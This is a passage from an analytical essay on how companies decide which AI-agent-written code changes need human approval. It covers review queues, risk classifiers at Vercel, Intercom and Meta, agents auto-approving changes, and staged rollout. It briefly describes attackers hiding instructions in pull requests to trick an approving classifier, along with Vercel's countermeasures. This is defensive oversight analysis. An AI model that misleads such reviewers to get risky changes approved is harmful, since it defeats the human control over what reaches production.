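An approver might need half an hour to find out those three facts about the column, which is not long for one deletion. But the total work of approval depends on the number of changes as well as the effort each deserves given the damage it could do, and agents increase the number of changes. Clinton says that engineers at Anthropic ship, on average, eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025.

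Suppose a reviewer has 12 hours a week for reviews and receives 40 changes. Thirty-six are minor and need 6 minutes each, and four are risky and need 90 minutes each, for a total of 9.6 hours. If agents double the number of changes and the mix stays the same, the total rises to 19.2 hours. The reviewer could spend 9 minutes on every change, which is enough for the minor ones but far too little for the risky ones, or spend all 12 hours on the eight risky changes and leave the other 72 unread. Most companies and researchers measure the load by counting changes per reviewer, and that count is the same in both cases.

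### How a queue forms

Changes start to pile up well before a reviewer runs out of time. For one reviewer who takes changes in the order they arrive, queueing theory gives a simple formula:

average days to clear a change = 1 / (changes the reviewer can finish per day − changes that arrive per day)

For a reviewer who can finish 10 changes a day, it gives these results:

| Arrivals per day | Average time to clear a change | Average number of changes waiting or under review |
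|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 days | 1 |
| 8 | 0.5 days | 4 |
| 9 | 1 day | 9 |
| 9.5 | 2 days | 19 |
| 10 or more | grows without limit | grows without limit |

In every row, the review itself takes an average of a tenth of a day, and the rest of the time is waiting. Queues form even at 8 arrivals a day because changes sometimes come in clusters and some reviews run long, and the reviewer can't use a quiet morning to review changes that haven't arrived yet. Increasing arrivals from 8 to 9.5 a day, a rise of less than 20%, makes the average change take four times as long.

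The formula assumes that changes arrive independently and at random, that review times vary at random (with many short reviews and a few very long ones), and that nobody withdraws a change because it has waited too long. Real changes often arrive in larger bunches than chance would produce, which makes waits longer. If a team leaves its agents running overnight, the reviewer may find 15 changes waiting at 9 a.m.

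Two such reviewers who receive 16 changes a day between them would clear the average change in 0.28 days if they shared a queue, compared with half a day if they kept separate ones, because neither would sit idle while the other had a backlog. This works only if either of them can review any change. The engineer who runs the finance export can't hand its reviews to someone unfamiliar with it, so sharing helps least with the reviews that depend most on a particular person's knowledge.

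A small rise in the effort per change can also greatly increase the time it takes to clear one. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites a finding by Zhong and colleagues that AI-generated code goes through 11.8% more rounds of review. If review time rose in proportion, a reviewer who used to finish 10 changes a day would finish 8.9. With 8 changes arriving a day, the average time to clear one would rise from half a day to slightly over a day.

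The formula also assumes that reviewers work at the same speed however long the queue gets, but they can either let changes wait or spend less time on each. If arrivals double from 8 a day to 16, a reviewer can keep the average wait at half a day by working at a rate of 18 changes a day. That means cutting the time for each from 48 minutes to 27. A manager who tracks only waiting times would not see that reviews had become shorter.

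Keeping the old standard of review limits how much a company gains from its agents. Clinton cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that speeding up one step of a process can save no more time than that step took. If a change took seven hours to write and three to review, an agent that writes eight times faster cuts the total from 10 hours to 3.9. Even an agent that wrote instantly would leave the three hours of review. This gives companies a strong incentive to shorten reviews.

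### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks the growth in code changes at an unnamed company that sells customer-support software. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests merged per engineer within a year. The researchers had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

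The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. AI may not account for all of this increase. When He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, and controlled for anything that affected all developers in the same month, their main estimate was that adoption multiplied output by 1.46.

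The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as before but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so each reviewer had about twice as many on average. The table shows how human review changed. The last column multiplies the later shares by the growth in volume, so its figures are approximate.

| Human review | Share before | Share after | Number after, for every 100 pull requests before |
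|---|---|---|---|
| At least one written comment | 39% | 21% | 65 |
| Approval without a comment | 50% | 47% | 146 |
| None | 11% | 32% | 99 |

As a group, people commented on 65 pull requests for every 39 they had commented on before. But the number that no person reviewed grew ninefold, and the number approved without comment nearly tripled. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, and almost all of the extra work consisted of approvals without comment. A careful reviewer may find nothing to say, so an approval without comment doesn't prove that the reviewer failed to examine the change. But the median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so reviewers typically had more to read in each one.

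Some of the decline in human review was deliberate, because late in the period the company began letting AI review and automatically approve some changes. The share of pull requests with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

The usual signs of trouble changed little. The researchers call the merge rate essentially flat, although it fell from 91% to 85%, and the share of pull requests that reverted an earlier one fell slightly. But they estimate that reverts per developer rose about 1.4 times while pull requests per developer rose 1.8 times, so people had more failed changes to clean up. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6 times, but the data don't show whether these fixed old faults or new ones.

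Many of the reviews that disappeared may have been catching very little, or the faults they would have caught may take longer to surface or cause harm that nobody repairs with a revert. For example, if a finance team closed its books using an incomplete file, the error would not appear in any of these counts. He and colleagues conclude only that they found no sudden drop in quality, which seems to be about all the figures can support. They also regard the company as a favorable case because it had no limit on AI spending and a lot of new code, where the gains were largest.

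After the June 2025 goal, changes that the company labelled as AI-created drew about 9% more human comments than others by the same author in the same month, after allowing for size, and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging. They didn't go through more rounds of review, although the AI-written changes in Zhong's data did. Both studies suggest that an AI-written change takes at least as much effort to review as a human-written one. The labelled changes were also about as likely as the rest to get a human review, so reviewers seem to have cut back on reviewing all changes, including those written by people.

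### Is review declining everywhere?

Public projects on GitHub show the opposite trend. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that over 50% of merged agent-written pull requests had no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, the usual rate for human-written pull requests. Two of these researchers also worked on the company study, in which the share without human review rose from 11% to 32%.

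Both trends can be real. Agents wrote about 90% of the company's pull requests by the end, so its reviewers had no spare time. Many public projects received far fewer, and their maintainers may have become more careful after some early experiments. But Agarwal and colleagues warn that their results depend on how they classify the developer who set the agent to work. In 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, that developer was the only person who examined the code, compared with 21.5% for human-written ones. Human oversight of agents looks stronger than oversight of people if that developer counts as a reviewer, and weaker if they count as the author.

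*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organisations that develop AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, a rate that had hardly changed since early 2024. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the study weighted its figures by contributor, which suggests that it comes from a minority of very active people. Among a group the study calls fleet operators, the review rate fell below 30%. Their rate was already unusually low in early 2024, at about 50%, before the study could detect any AI-written pull requests. Comments per thousand lines declined for every kind of pull request, which is consistent with reviewers being short of time for all of them.

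Agarwal and colleagues turned to practitioners' opinions because figures like these show what is changing but not why. They gathered 38,709 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads, sampled 3,100 that discussed code review, and had a language model label the claims in them. They then worked out by hand how the claims fitted together. Some writers thought human review had become the main bottleneck, some thought companies could drop it, and others thought developers would stop understanding their own software without it.

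The resulting theory is that review largely determines whether agents improve or damage a team's software, and that the effect depends on the reviewers' expertise and how the team organises the work. This would explain why the same technology came with more human review in one place and less in another. However, the documents are opinions, some from companies that sell review tools, and a language model may have written a few. The researchers present their theory as something to test.

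### Thirty thousand merges a day

At some volumes, no plausible number of reviewers would be enough. Anthropic merged an average of about 2,500 changes a day in May 2026 and more than 30,000 in September, according to @IT's *1年以内に他社も「もうGitは限界」 1日3万マージに激増のAnthropicが明かす「AIエージェント規模」開発インフラ構築の裏側* (2026), a Japanese summary of one of the company's engineering posts. If each reviewer could finish 10 changes a day, Anthropic would have needed about 250 full-time reviewers in May and more than 3,000 in September to review every change. @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」 1日3万の変更をさばくAnthropicが明かす、差し戻し40％減のコードレビュー術* (2026), which summarizes a second post, reports that the company considers it extremely difficult, if not impossible, for people to read every line at this pace.

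Automated checks can become a bottleneck too. Many teams use a merge queue, which tests each change against the newest version of the shared code before merging it. This catches changes that work separately but fail together. A simple queue locks the shared code while it handles each change, so if each lock lasted a minute, the queue could merge at most 1,440 changes a day. Merging 30,000 a day would mean finishing one every 2.9 seconds.

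*Redesigning source control at Anthropic* describes how the company moved its main repository over five months from Git, the standard tool for storing and merging code, to its own system, Scion. Thousands of changes can now merge in parallel. @IT reports that Anthropic concentrates on automated testing between merge and deployment, and that Claude fixes the resulting conflicts.

Someone who approves a merge under this system can't assume that the change works with everything else merged in the same minute. The decision to deploy therefore matters more, but it may cover many changes at once, since 30,000 a day is 1,250 an hour. Whoever makes that decision has to rely on the tests and on a record of which changes need special attention.

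The seven engineers who built Scion say they now review the intent of each change instead of reading it line by line. They say they often had to stop Claude from breaking a core constraint or making the design too elaborate. So reviewing intent caught some serious mistakes, but these engineers had designed the system. Another Anthropic team, which builds Claude Code, faces similar growth but still uses a merge queue and blocks any change that fails its checks.

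Steve Yegge, a programmer who has about 40 agents working on an online game, went further than Anthropic. His agents produce around 175 commits a day and sometimes 250, but one build (assembling and testing the whole program) takes half an hour, which allows 48 builds a day. He tried testing commits in batches of 10 and searching each failed batch for the commit that broke it. If one commit in 20 broke the build, about 40% of batches would fail, and each failure would take three or four more builds to trace. Testing 175 commits a day this way would take about 42 of the 48 builds, and testing 250 would take 60. When his queue reached 166, Yegge began merging 120 to 150 commits at once and sending agents to repair whatever broke.

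In *Steve Yegge Deleted the Wrong Thing*, Danjou accepts the arithmetic but objects to the remedy. When a change fails before the merge, the agent responsible for it still has its goal and plan. After the merge, the agents have finished, and whoever does the repair must reconstruct what 150 of them were trying to do. Danjou sells merge queues, as he points out, but his objection also matters for human approval, because an owner choosing between a repair and a rollback at night needs to know what the failing change was for. A team could preserve much of this information by storing each agent's instructions and plan with its change.

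Faster merging may also just make changes wait longer at the next step. GitLab, which sells tools for testing, security review and deployment, warns in *Scaling Git for the agentic software factory* (2026) that code written in seconds has little value if it then waits hours for any of those steps.

### Who carries the load?

The Claude Code team treats human time as scarce and wants no more than one person, who may be the author, involved in most pull requests. According to @IT, it tracks how many human approvals and comments each pull request receives and how long it waits for a person. It also tracks reverts and incidents, reasoning that if these rise, the team has only moved human work from reviewing changes to repairing them. The same test could apply between teams. If the database team in the invented case saved 30 minutes by skipping the questions about the column, and finance then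 lost an evening, the company saved no time overall.

Reviewers can also end up doing work that the author skipped. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* uses the term "reviewability debt" for the explaining, testing and future maintenance left to them. A correct change can still carry a lot of this debt if the reviewer has to work out what it is for. The practitioners surveyed said they would spend time on an AI-written pull request if it had a limited scope, a reason grounded in the project, evidence beyond the automated checks, an author who answered questions, and someone to maintain the code later. The study has the same lead author and number of respondents as the Rahman survey, so it probably reports on the same people and shouldn't count as separate evidence.

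Inside a company, a manager can send a poor pull request back to a colleague and expect a better one. Open-source maintainers have less control over contributors, many of whom never return. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites an older study in which casual contributors made up 49% of the contributors to popular GitHub projects but made under 2% of commits. Agents let these people submit much more, but they don't give maintainers more time. In a study of 294 repositories that the paper also cites, Afroz and colleagues estimated that the merge rate for one-time contributors was 18% lower than it would have been without AI-generated contributions. Some of those contributors may have submitted worse code, while others may have submitted good code that maintainers no longer had time to read.

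### Where experienced reviewers come from

He and colleagues cite research in which AI-assisted output left more of the maintenance work to a shrinking group of experienced reviewers. They also cite evidence that the ability to check AI's work is concentrated among experienced developers, and that access to AI widens the gap. Training more people should help in the long run, but reviewers need years to learn a system, and a company can double its agents in an afternoon.

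At the company in the study, some of the experienced people best able to judge how much a change could break were also adding more changes to the review queue. Adopting AI raised pull requests by about 42% among senior engineers and about 86% among managers, many of whom had submitted little code before.

Junior developers learn partly from comments on their work. The share of reviews with comments fell from 39% to 21%, but the average developer was submitting twice as many pull requests, so the amount of feedback per person may not have fallen. Each developer had about eight pull requests a month with human comments before (39% of 21.2) and nine after (21% of 44.3). But developers may learn very little from a criticism they pass to an agent, because they don't have to understand it the way they would if they had written the code themselves.

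Open-source projects face a harder choice, because some of today's newcomers become their future maintainers. Maintainers who set aside AI-written changes from strangers protect their time but turn away some people who would have stayed. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites a survey, from before the spread of agents, of contributors whose pull requests had not been accepted. About 30% said the experience had demotivated them or discouraged them from contributing again. Respondents to the 2026 survey would judge newcomers more by how they took part in the review than by their past record, which at least gives people without a record a chance.

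## Which changes should need a person's approval?

If people can't examine every change, a company has to decide which ones deserve their time. A review is worth its cost when

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the change would do harm, d is the chance that a reviewer would catch the problem, L is the loss if nobody does, and c is the cost of the review, including the cost of making the change wait. If p is 1%, d is 30% and c is $100, the review pays when the loss would exceed $100 / (0.01 × 0.30), or about $33,000. The table gives the break-even loss for other values of p and d, with c still at $100.

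| Chance of harm | Reviewer catches 5% | Reviewer catches 30% | Reviewer catches 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $2,000,000 | $333,000 | $125,000 |
| 1% | $200,000 | $33,000 | $12,500 |
| 5% | $40,000 | $6,700 | $2,500 |

Whether a change is worth reviewing depends partly on who would review it. The column deletion has an expected loss of $200, based on a 1% chance that someone still needs the column and a $20,000 loss if they do. A reviewer with a 30% chance of catching the problem would save $60 on average, which is less than the review costs. The engineer who runs the finance export might catch it 80% of the time, which would save $160 on average.

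The 5% column is realistic. Only problems that the automated checks miss should count toward d, and Anthropic's testers refused about 5% of the dangerous commands that its automated check missed.

The rule treats a 1% chance of losing $10 million as equivalent to a certain loss of $100,000, which is wrong for a company that a $10 million loss would bankrupt. It also leaves out the value of what people learn by reviewing, and it can't override a law or contract that requires a review.

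### Why the numbers are hard to get

Companies' own records give very different values for p. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026) reports that about 5% of code changes at Prime Video, Amazon's streaming service, have caused incidents. In *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024) counted 305 severe incidents against 181,052 changes in one part of Meta, or about 0.17%. With d at 30% and c at $100, the break-even loss is about $6,700 at Prime Video's rate and nearly $200,000 at Meta's. The two companies probably define an incident differently. Both rates also exclude harm that existing reviews and tests prevented, so they understate the risk of an unreviewed change. Each rate is an average over all kinds of changes, from spelling corrections to database migrations.

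L is even harder to estimate, because a few disasters can account for most of the total loss. Suppose that of every 1,000 harmful changes, 999 cost $1,000 each and one costs $50 million. The average loss is about $51,000. But a company that has had 50 incidents has a 95% chance of never having had a $50 million loss, in which case it will estimate the average at $1,000. With p at 1% and d at 30%, a review will then seem to save $3 when it actually saves about $153.

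Reviewing more changes probably also lowers d, as Anthropic's test with planted commands suggested. If a run of trivial reviews tires someone enough to lower d from 30% to 25% on a single change with a 5% chance of a $1 million loss, the expected loss from that change rises by $2,500. A decision about whether to review trivial changes should therefore account for the attention they take from other reviews, as well as the longer queue.

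### Sorting by damage or by author

Some rules sort changes by whether AI helped write them. The sign-off rule that Amazon denies introducing would have done this. Authorship can affect p, and perhaps d if the code is harder to follow, but it doesn't affect L. Deleting the column does the finance team the same harm whoever wrote the 12 lines. If AI-written changes were twice as likely to do harm, the break-even loss would halve, but the possible loss from a change to a payment system can be thousands of times greater than from a change to a button's color. A rule based on authorship would also send over 93% of Intercom's pull requests to a person for approval.

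Reviewers are more cautious about AI-written changes even when little is at stake. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* asked practitioners whether they would accept a change without further explanation once it had passed its automated checks. For documentation, 85.4% were willing if a person had written the change and 66.9% if AI had. For minor cleanup the shares were 86.2% and 73.6%, and for added tests 79.5% and 61.5%. The study found no evidence that the difference depended on reviewing experience. Some of this caution may be sensible, since misleading documentation can cause trouble later, but it uses up attention that riskier changes need.

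Authorship matters more in open-source projects, where maintainers often don't know whether a contributor will take responsibility for the code. Rahman and colleagues cite evidence linking these projects' policies on AI use to more disclosure and more extensive discussion during review.

Bhati (2026), in the research synthesis *Beyond Code Generation*, argues for matching the review to the risk. A dangerous change might need independent security checks, tests and the code owner's approval, while a documentation change might need very little. This depends on someone judging the risk correctly. Athena Intel's *What code review becomes* (2026) describes a company that sends changes to its database structure to a senior engineer and lets routine reorganisation of code through with automated checks. Its first production incident after agents took over most of the coding came from "a 'mechanical'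 change that wasn't". Kamalı and colleagues also warn that a change's risk can be misjudged, and suggest a further check on how changes are classified.

### Vercel's experiment

Vercel, which hosts websites and sells AI tools to developers, has published an unusually detailed account of letting an agent approve changes. Its *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* concerns a codebase that contains the company's public website, documentation, sign-up process and customer dashboard, and receives over 400 pull requests a week. A person used to approve every pull request, and each waited an average of 29 hours between being marked ready for review and merging. Over half of the approvals came without a comment, and 18% of pull requests got a cursory approval in under five minutes.

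Vercel built a classifier on Google's Gemini model that reads a pull request's diff, title and description and labels it high or low risk. Changes to login, payments, data integrity, security or infrastructure count as high risk and need a person's approval. Changes to styling, tests, documentation, the internal structure of code, or features that are switched off count as low risk. The classifier must quote lines from the diff before it gives a label, and it labels the pull request low risk if it finds no evidence of risk there. Vercel tuned it to err on the side of high risk.

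Two fixed rules apply regardless of the classifier's output. Any change to 100 or more files counts as high-risk, and any change to certain protected parts of the code needs a person's review.

The classifier flagged 93% of changes affecting data integrity and 92% of security changes as high-risk, compared with 0.2% of styling changes and 0.4% of documentation changes. It labeled about one in 13 of the data integrity and security changes low-risk. Some of those may have been harmless, and the fixed rules would have sent others to a person anyway. Each assessment cost about five cents.

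Vercel introduced the system in three stages. At first, the labels had no effect while engineers compared them with their own judgment. Making the classifier accurate enough took about three weeks of adjusting its instructions. Next, an agent posted the label and its reasoning on each pull request, where engineers could mark the label as wrong. Finally, the agent began approving low-risk changes itself. Vercel had decided in advance to stop if reverts or rollbacks rose to three times their usual rate, or if the engineers turned against the system.

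During the experiment, 671 low-risk changes skipped human review, and Vercel reverted none of them. It reverted two of the 513 low-risk changes that people reviewed, or 0.39%. Rollbacks of the live site fell from 2.8 a week to 1.9, and Vercel traced none of them to an automatically approved change. The one rollback that followed an incident involved a change to how the site redirects visitors. The classifier had marked that change high-risk, and a person had reviewed, approved and merged it.

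Reviewers' load fell from 13 pull requests a week to just over five. Large high-risk changes got their first review after 9 hours instead of 24.7, and the share of reviews that raised a security concern rose from 6.3% to 27.2%. That suggests d may have risen for the changes that mattered most. However, the high-risk label itself may have prompted people to mention security, and Vercel doesn't report how many of the concerns were justified. The share of high-risk changes that people rubber-stamped fell only slightly, from 12.4% to 11.9%.

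### What 671 changes can show

Authors could still ask for a review of a low-risk change, and 513 such changes were reviewed. People probably sought reviews of the changes that worried them, so the reviewed and unreviewed groups may have differed in risk from the start. Even if the groups were equally risky and reviews had no effect, both reverts would have fallen in the reviewed group about 19% of the time by chance. The comparison therefore can't show whether skipping review made these changes safer or more dangerous. But changes labeled low-risk rarely led to a revert, with or without review. Vercel calculates that the true revert rate for those that skipped review is probably no higher than 0.6%.

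A low revert rate is weak evidence about rare disasters. If one change in 5,000 caused a disaster, the chance of seeing no disasters in 671 changes would be (1 − 1/5,000)^671, or about 87%. About 230 changes a week now skip review, so Vercel would reach 5,000 in roughly five months. If a disaster cost $10 million and a reviewer had a 30% chance of preventing it, each review would save an average of $600, more than it costs, even though the experiment had found nothing wrong. At a 5% chance, each review would save $100, just enough to cover its cost.

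The classifier also has access only to the diff, title and description. It would probably flag the column deletion, because that alters stored data. But renaming a heading in a file that a partner company downloads every night might look like ordinary tidying, because nothing in the diff would show that the partner's software depends on the old name. A harmless-looking diff is therefore weak evidence that such a change is safe. Stark explains that the agent at Ona, another software vendor, instead approves a change only if it meets every item on a list of low-risk criteria, and that a person still does the merging.

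An attacker could also try to mislead the classifier. To make this harder, Vercel removes invisible characters that can hide instructions, and never automatically approves changes from first-time contributors. Vercel says that the worst a successful attack could do is get one low-risk change approved automatically. That seems too optimistic, since an attacker would try to get a dangerous change labelled low-risk.

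### Intercom's and Anthropic's rules

Intercom's agent approves over 19% of pull requests without a human reviewer, though any engineer can still ask for a human review. Intercom began with a pilot of just over 100 pull requests and reverted none of those the agent approved. In the first four weeks of wider use, it deployed another 497 that AI had both written and approved.

The company also compared how often it reverted code by who had written it:

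| | AI-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Backend (code on the company's servers) | 0.53% | 5.39% |
| Frontend (code that users see and operate) | 0.22% | 2.00% |

These figures compare authors, not approvers, and people may have approved much of the AI-written code. Agents now do most of the work at Intercom, so the few changes people still write may be unusually difficult or urgent. Intercom doesn't say whether it adjusted for size, type of work or date. The low revert rate for AI-written code also makes the pilot less informative. At a rate of 0.53%, 100 changes would produce no reverts about 59% of the time, whoever approved them.

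Intercom's downtime figures measure harm more directly. Downtime from faulty code changes fell by 35% while deployments doubled, so downtime per deployment fell by about two-thirds. But the figures cover all of the company's changes over nine months in which it altered much else about how it works. Intercom adds that people had approved every product change that caused an outage in the past. This shows that human approval doesn't prevent every outage, but it doesn't show that an agent would do better, because people had also approved the changes that worked.

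Anthropic sorts its code into risk tiers and keeps human review for regulated or critical code, including some entire codebases. Agents can approve changes to the rest, and people then check a sample of those approvals, weighted toward the riskier ones. Clinton doesn't give the share of changes that agents approve alone or how often those changes fail. A new reviewing agent starts in "shadow mode", where it posts comments but a person still has to approve. The security team also plants malicious changes to see whether the agent catches them, which measures d directly.

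Sampling is better at finding common faults than rare ones. Suppose 10 in every 10,000 automatic approvals are bad, and people check a random 5% of all automatic approvals. For every 10,000 approvals, the sample will contain half a bad one on average, and a reviewer who catches 30% of problems would find a bad approval in about one of every seven such samples. Sampling riskier changes more heavily improves the odds, provided the risk tiers are right.

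The Claude Code team at Anthropic decides which changes need a person's approval by where they are in the code. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), Cat Wu, who leads the product, said that a designated owner manually reviews every change to its core, while Claude alone reviews many changes to the outer layers. The team took more than six months to reach this arrangement. It removed the human reviewer from particular files once it believed that the automated review was catching every problem in them, though it could only judge this by the problems that somebody had noticed. When a change causes an incident, the team adds that change to a set of test cases for future versions of the automated reviewer.

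Even when a person reviews a change at Anthropic, the review may be light. In a talk summarised by O'Reilly, a technical publisher, Wu said that for most pull requests the human reviewer skims for obvious problems and poor design, and assumes that the code works. The author is responsible for the change, including any bugs that appear after deployment, and for now must understand every line. That leaves most of the human checking to the person who asked for the change, who may know its purpose well but is the least independent reviewer available.

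### Meta's risk scores

Meta was scoring changes by risk before agents wrote most software. It used to freeze its code during busy periods such as Black Friday. At first, the release team decided what to freeze. Later, experts listed risky files, but the lists needed constant updating and blocked even changes to comments. Meta then turned to a statistical model that used about a dozen facts about each change, such as how many files it touched, how well its author knew those files, and whether those files had been involved in an earlier incident.

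Abreu and colleagues compared that model with language models trained on past changes, using records from July to October 2023. The 5% of changes that the best language model ranked riskiest included 26.2% of those that had caused severe incidents. The top 10% included 42.3%, and the top half included 88.5%. This is much better than chance, but the half ranked safest still accounted for 11.5%, or about 35 severe incidents in three months.

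About 0.88% of changes in the riskiest 5% caused a severe incident, compared with 0.039% in the safest half. Under the break-even rule, with d at 30% and c at $100, reviewing the riskiest group pays if a severe incident costs more than about $38,000, and reviewing the safest half pays if it costs more than about $860,000. Meta doesn't publish what its incidents cost, so outsiders can't tell whether leaving the safest half unreviewed would save money. The score also doesn't estimate how bad an incident would be, only how likely it is.

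Meta (2025) reported that during one sensitive period in 2024 it used the scores to let through more than 10,000 changes that a freeze would have blocked, with minimal impact on live systems. It also noted that configuration changes cause many incidents and need separate models, which were at an earlier stage of development.

Prime Video's model, which reads only the diff, flagged 78.8% of the changes that caused incidents, and 92.6% of the changes it flagged had caused one. If those rates held in ordinary use and 5% of changes were dangerous, about 1.1% of the changes it did not flag would still cause incidents. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* suggests that clearing the unflagged changes would not compromise safety, but that depends on how much harm those incidents would do.

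Meta has since moved from using risk scores to block changes to using them to approve changes without human review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called RADAR, which combines the risk score with fixed exclusions, automated tests and a review by a language model. By the time of the paper, RADAR had examined 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. The changes it examined were reverted a third as often as other changes and caused production incidents a fiftieth as often.

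Most of that difference could come from the selection, since RADAR exists to pick out safe changes. In the 2023 records, when changes were ranked by score alone, the safer half had about an eighth of the incident rate of the riskier half, and RADAR adds several more filters. Its reported rates also cover all the changes it examined, including those it didn't merge. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that changes weren't assigned to RADAR at random. They say that relaxing the threshold from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50% did not reduce safety, but they don't give separate incident rates for before and after.

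A footnote in the paper is relevant to d. Its wording is loose, but experts who examined the incidents apparently judged that a human reviewer would have caught none of them. If they were right, review would have prevented none of the harm. But the experts worked at the company that built the system, and the paper doesn't explain how they reached this judgment.

RADAR takes authorship into account differently from Amazon's reported rule. By default, a human-written change must be among the safest 5% to qualify. Changes from an approved "runbook", a fixed set of instructions that an AI agent applies repeatedly, need only be among the safest 50%. A runbook does one narrow job and must go 60 days without causing an incident, and a daily cap limits how many times it can repeat a mistake. RADAR makes good use of authorship as evidence about p because it judges each source of changes separately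 instead of treating all AI-written code alike. But 60 days can include two month-ends and no annual audit, so a runbook's record may not reveal faults that appear only at an audit.

The strongest evidence on the riskiest changes comes from two randomised trials at Meta. In *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues studied over 15,000 changes in the riskiest 5%. A randomly chosen group of these got an extra reviewer and a warning before merging, which engineers could bypass by giving a reason. These changes received more comments and revisions. The share whose final version scored below the high-risk threshold rose by 9.56%, while reviewing time rose by 0.45%. Engineers complained that the extra reviewers often lacked the relevant context. In the second trial, with over 5,000 changes, reviewers chosen by a new method commented 9.94% more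 often and accepted changes 7.77% more often.

So extra review of risky changes can add little burden, and who reviews a change affects how much they contribute. Neither trial measured whether fewer incidents followed. A lower score means only that the model rates the change as safer, and Paraspatki and colleagues say that such measures may not translate into fewer incidents.

### What a revert rate leaves out

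Vercel, Intercom and Meta all use reverts as evidence of safety. A revert happens only if somebody notices a problem, traces it to a particular change and decides that undoing the change is the best response. The column deletion might never count as a revert, because the team would repair it by restoring a backup.

The rate also counts every revert equally, whether the change misspelled a heading or closed the shop for six hours. Some reverts are precautions taken when no harm has occurred. Adams and colleagues add that teams can fix a fault without declaring an incident, and that when several changes go live close together, it can be hard to tell which one caused a problem.

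Agents may lower revert rates without making code any safer, because a team has less reason to undo a change when an agent can correct it in five minutes. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) therefore looks for follow-up fixes to agents' merged pull requests and compares them with a human baseline. It cites a study by Rahman and Shihab in which people and agents later modified agent-written code less often than human-written code. However, the changes to agent-written code were more often fixes than adaptations to new needs, while the reverse was true of human-written code. The overall rate of edits doesn't show this difference.

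Tracking downtime, corrupted records, follow-up fixes and repair hours together would give a better picture, although these data take longer to collect. Rare disasters would still be hard to measure. A company would need about 15,000 changes in a row without a disaster to be 95% confident that fewer than one change in 5,000 causes one. Vercel would need about 15 months to reach that number at its rate of about 230 unreviewed changes a week. Meta already has enough changes for such a test, but its paper reports only how RADAR's incident rate compares with the rate for other changes.

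### Where to draw the line

It makes sense to sort changes first by the damage they could do, because people can often judge that without knowing whether the code is correct. They can ask whether a change deletes or overwrites stored data, affects payments or permissions, alters something other teams use, or would take more than an hour to undo. If any answer is yes, or nobody knows, the change should go to a person who understands what it could harm. A risk score can then help sort the rest.

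A low risk score shouldn't exempt a change that could do enormous damage. If a change could cause a $10 million loss, and a $100 review has a 30% chance of preventing it, review is worth the money whenever the chance of harm is above one in 30,000. The safest half of Meta's changes caused about one severe incident per 2,600 changes, which is more than ten times that threshold.

If these rules still select more changes than people have time to review, the company should rank the changes by how much money each hour of review would save on average. Suppose one change has a 0.1% chance of causing a $5 million loss, and a two-hour review has a 60% chance of preventing it. The review saves $3,000 on average, or $1,500 an hour. Another change has a 5% chance of causing a $10,000 loss, and a 15-minute review has the same 60% chance of preventing it. That review saves $300 on average, or $1,200 an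 hour. The reviewer should start with the first change, even though it is less likely to cause a loss. Whoever sets the cutoff for review should record which changes it leaves unreviewed, because that person is accepting the risk on behalf of everyone those changes could harm.

The wording of a company's categories can affect how a change is treated. RADAR's reviewing agent treats the removal of dead code as a sign of safety, while Vercel's classifier treats changes to data integrity as high-risk. The agent's description of the column deletion, "remove an unused column", fits the first category, but the 12 lines delete stored data, which fits the second. A fixed rule would avoid this ambiguity. For example, if a company required approval for every deletion of stored data from each team whose account had read the table in the past year, the request would reach the engineer who runs the finance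 export.

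## When can staged release and rollback stand in for approval?

An approver tries to stop a harmful change before it goes live. A team can instead release the change to a few users, watch what happens, and undo it if something breaks. This can catch faults that no reviewer would have predicted, and it takes less human time when agents produce hundreds of changes a week. But several of the largest recent outages began with changes that companies had released at least partly in stages.

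### Five ways to limit the damage

A canary release exposes a small share of users or machines to a change first. The benefit is easy to calculate:

user-hours lost = number of users × share exposed × hours until the fault is gone

Suppose a service has a million users, and the team notices a fault in a change and rolls the change back within 15 minutes. A full release would expose users to the fault for up to 1,000,000 × 0.25 = 250,000 user-hours, compared with 2,500 if the change had reached only 1% of them.

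This assumes that the team notices the fault equally fast in both cases, but 10,000 people complain less than a million do. If the team took 10 times as long to notice the fault at 1% exposure, it would cause 25,000 user-hours of disruption, still a tenth of the amount at full release. The advantage disappears if the fault lasts 100 times as long, or 25 hours, which could happen if nobody watches the canary over a weekend. Canaries also miss rare faults. A fault that affects one user in 10,000 has a 37% chance of affecting nobody in a group of 10,000, but at full release it would affect about 100 people.

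Four other techniques are common. A feature flag is a switch that turns code on for chosen users, so a team can try a new feature on its own staff and turn it off without redeploying. Some companies run isolated copies of a service for different groups of customers, so that a failure in one copy leaves the others working. Narrow permissions limit what faulty code can do. For example, if the account that runs the first team's database scripts could add columns but not delete them, the 12-line change would fail. With automatic rollback, monitoring software restores the earlier version when errors or delays exceed a set limit.

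| Technique | What it reduces | Where it stops helping |
|---|---|---|
| Canary release | Extent | Changes to something that all users share |
| Feature flag | Extent, and time to undo | Effects the code had while it was on |
| Isolated copies | Extent | Faults that spread from one copy to the next |
| Narrow permissions | Severity and extent | Harm done with permissions the code needs |
| Automatic rollback | Time until someone responds, and time to undo | Harm that the monitoring doesn't measure |

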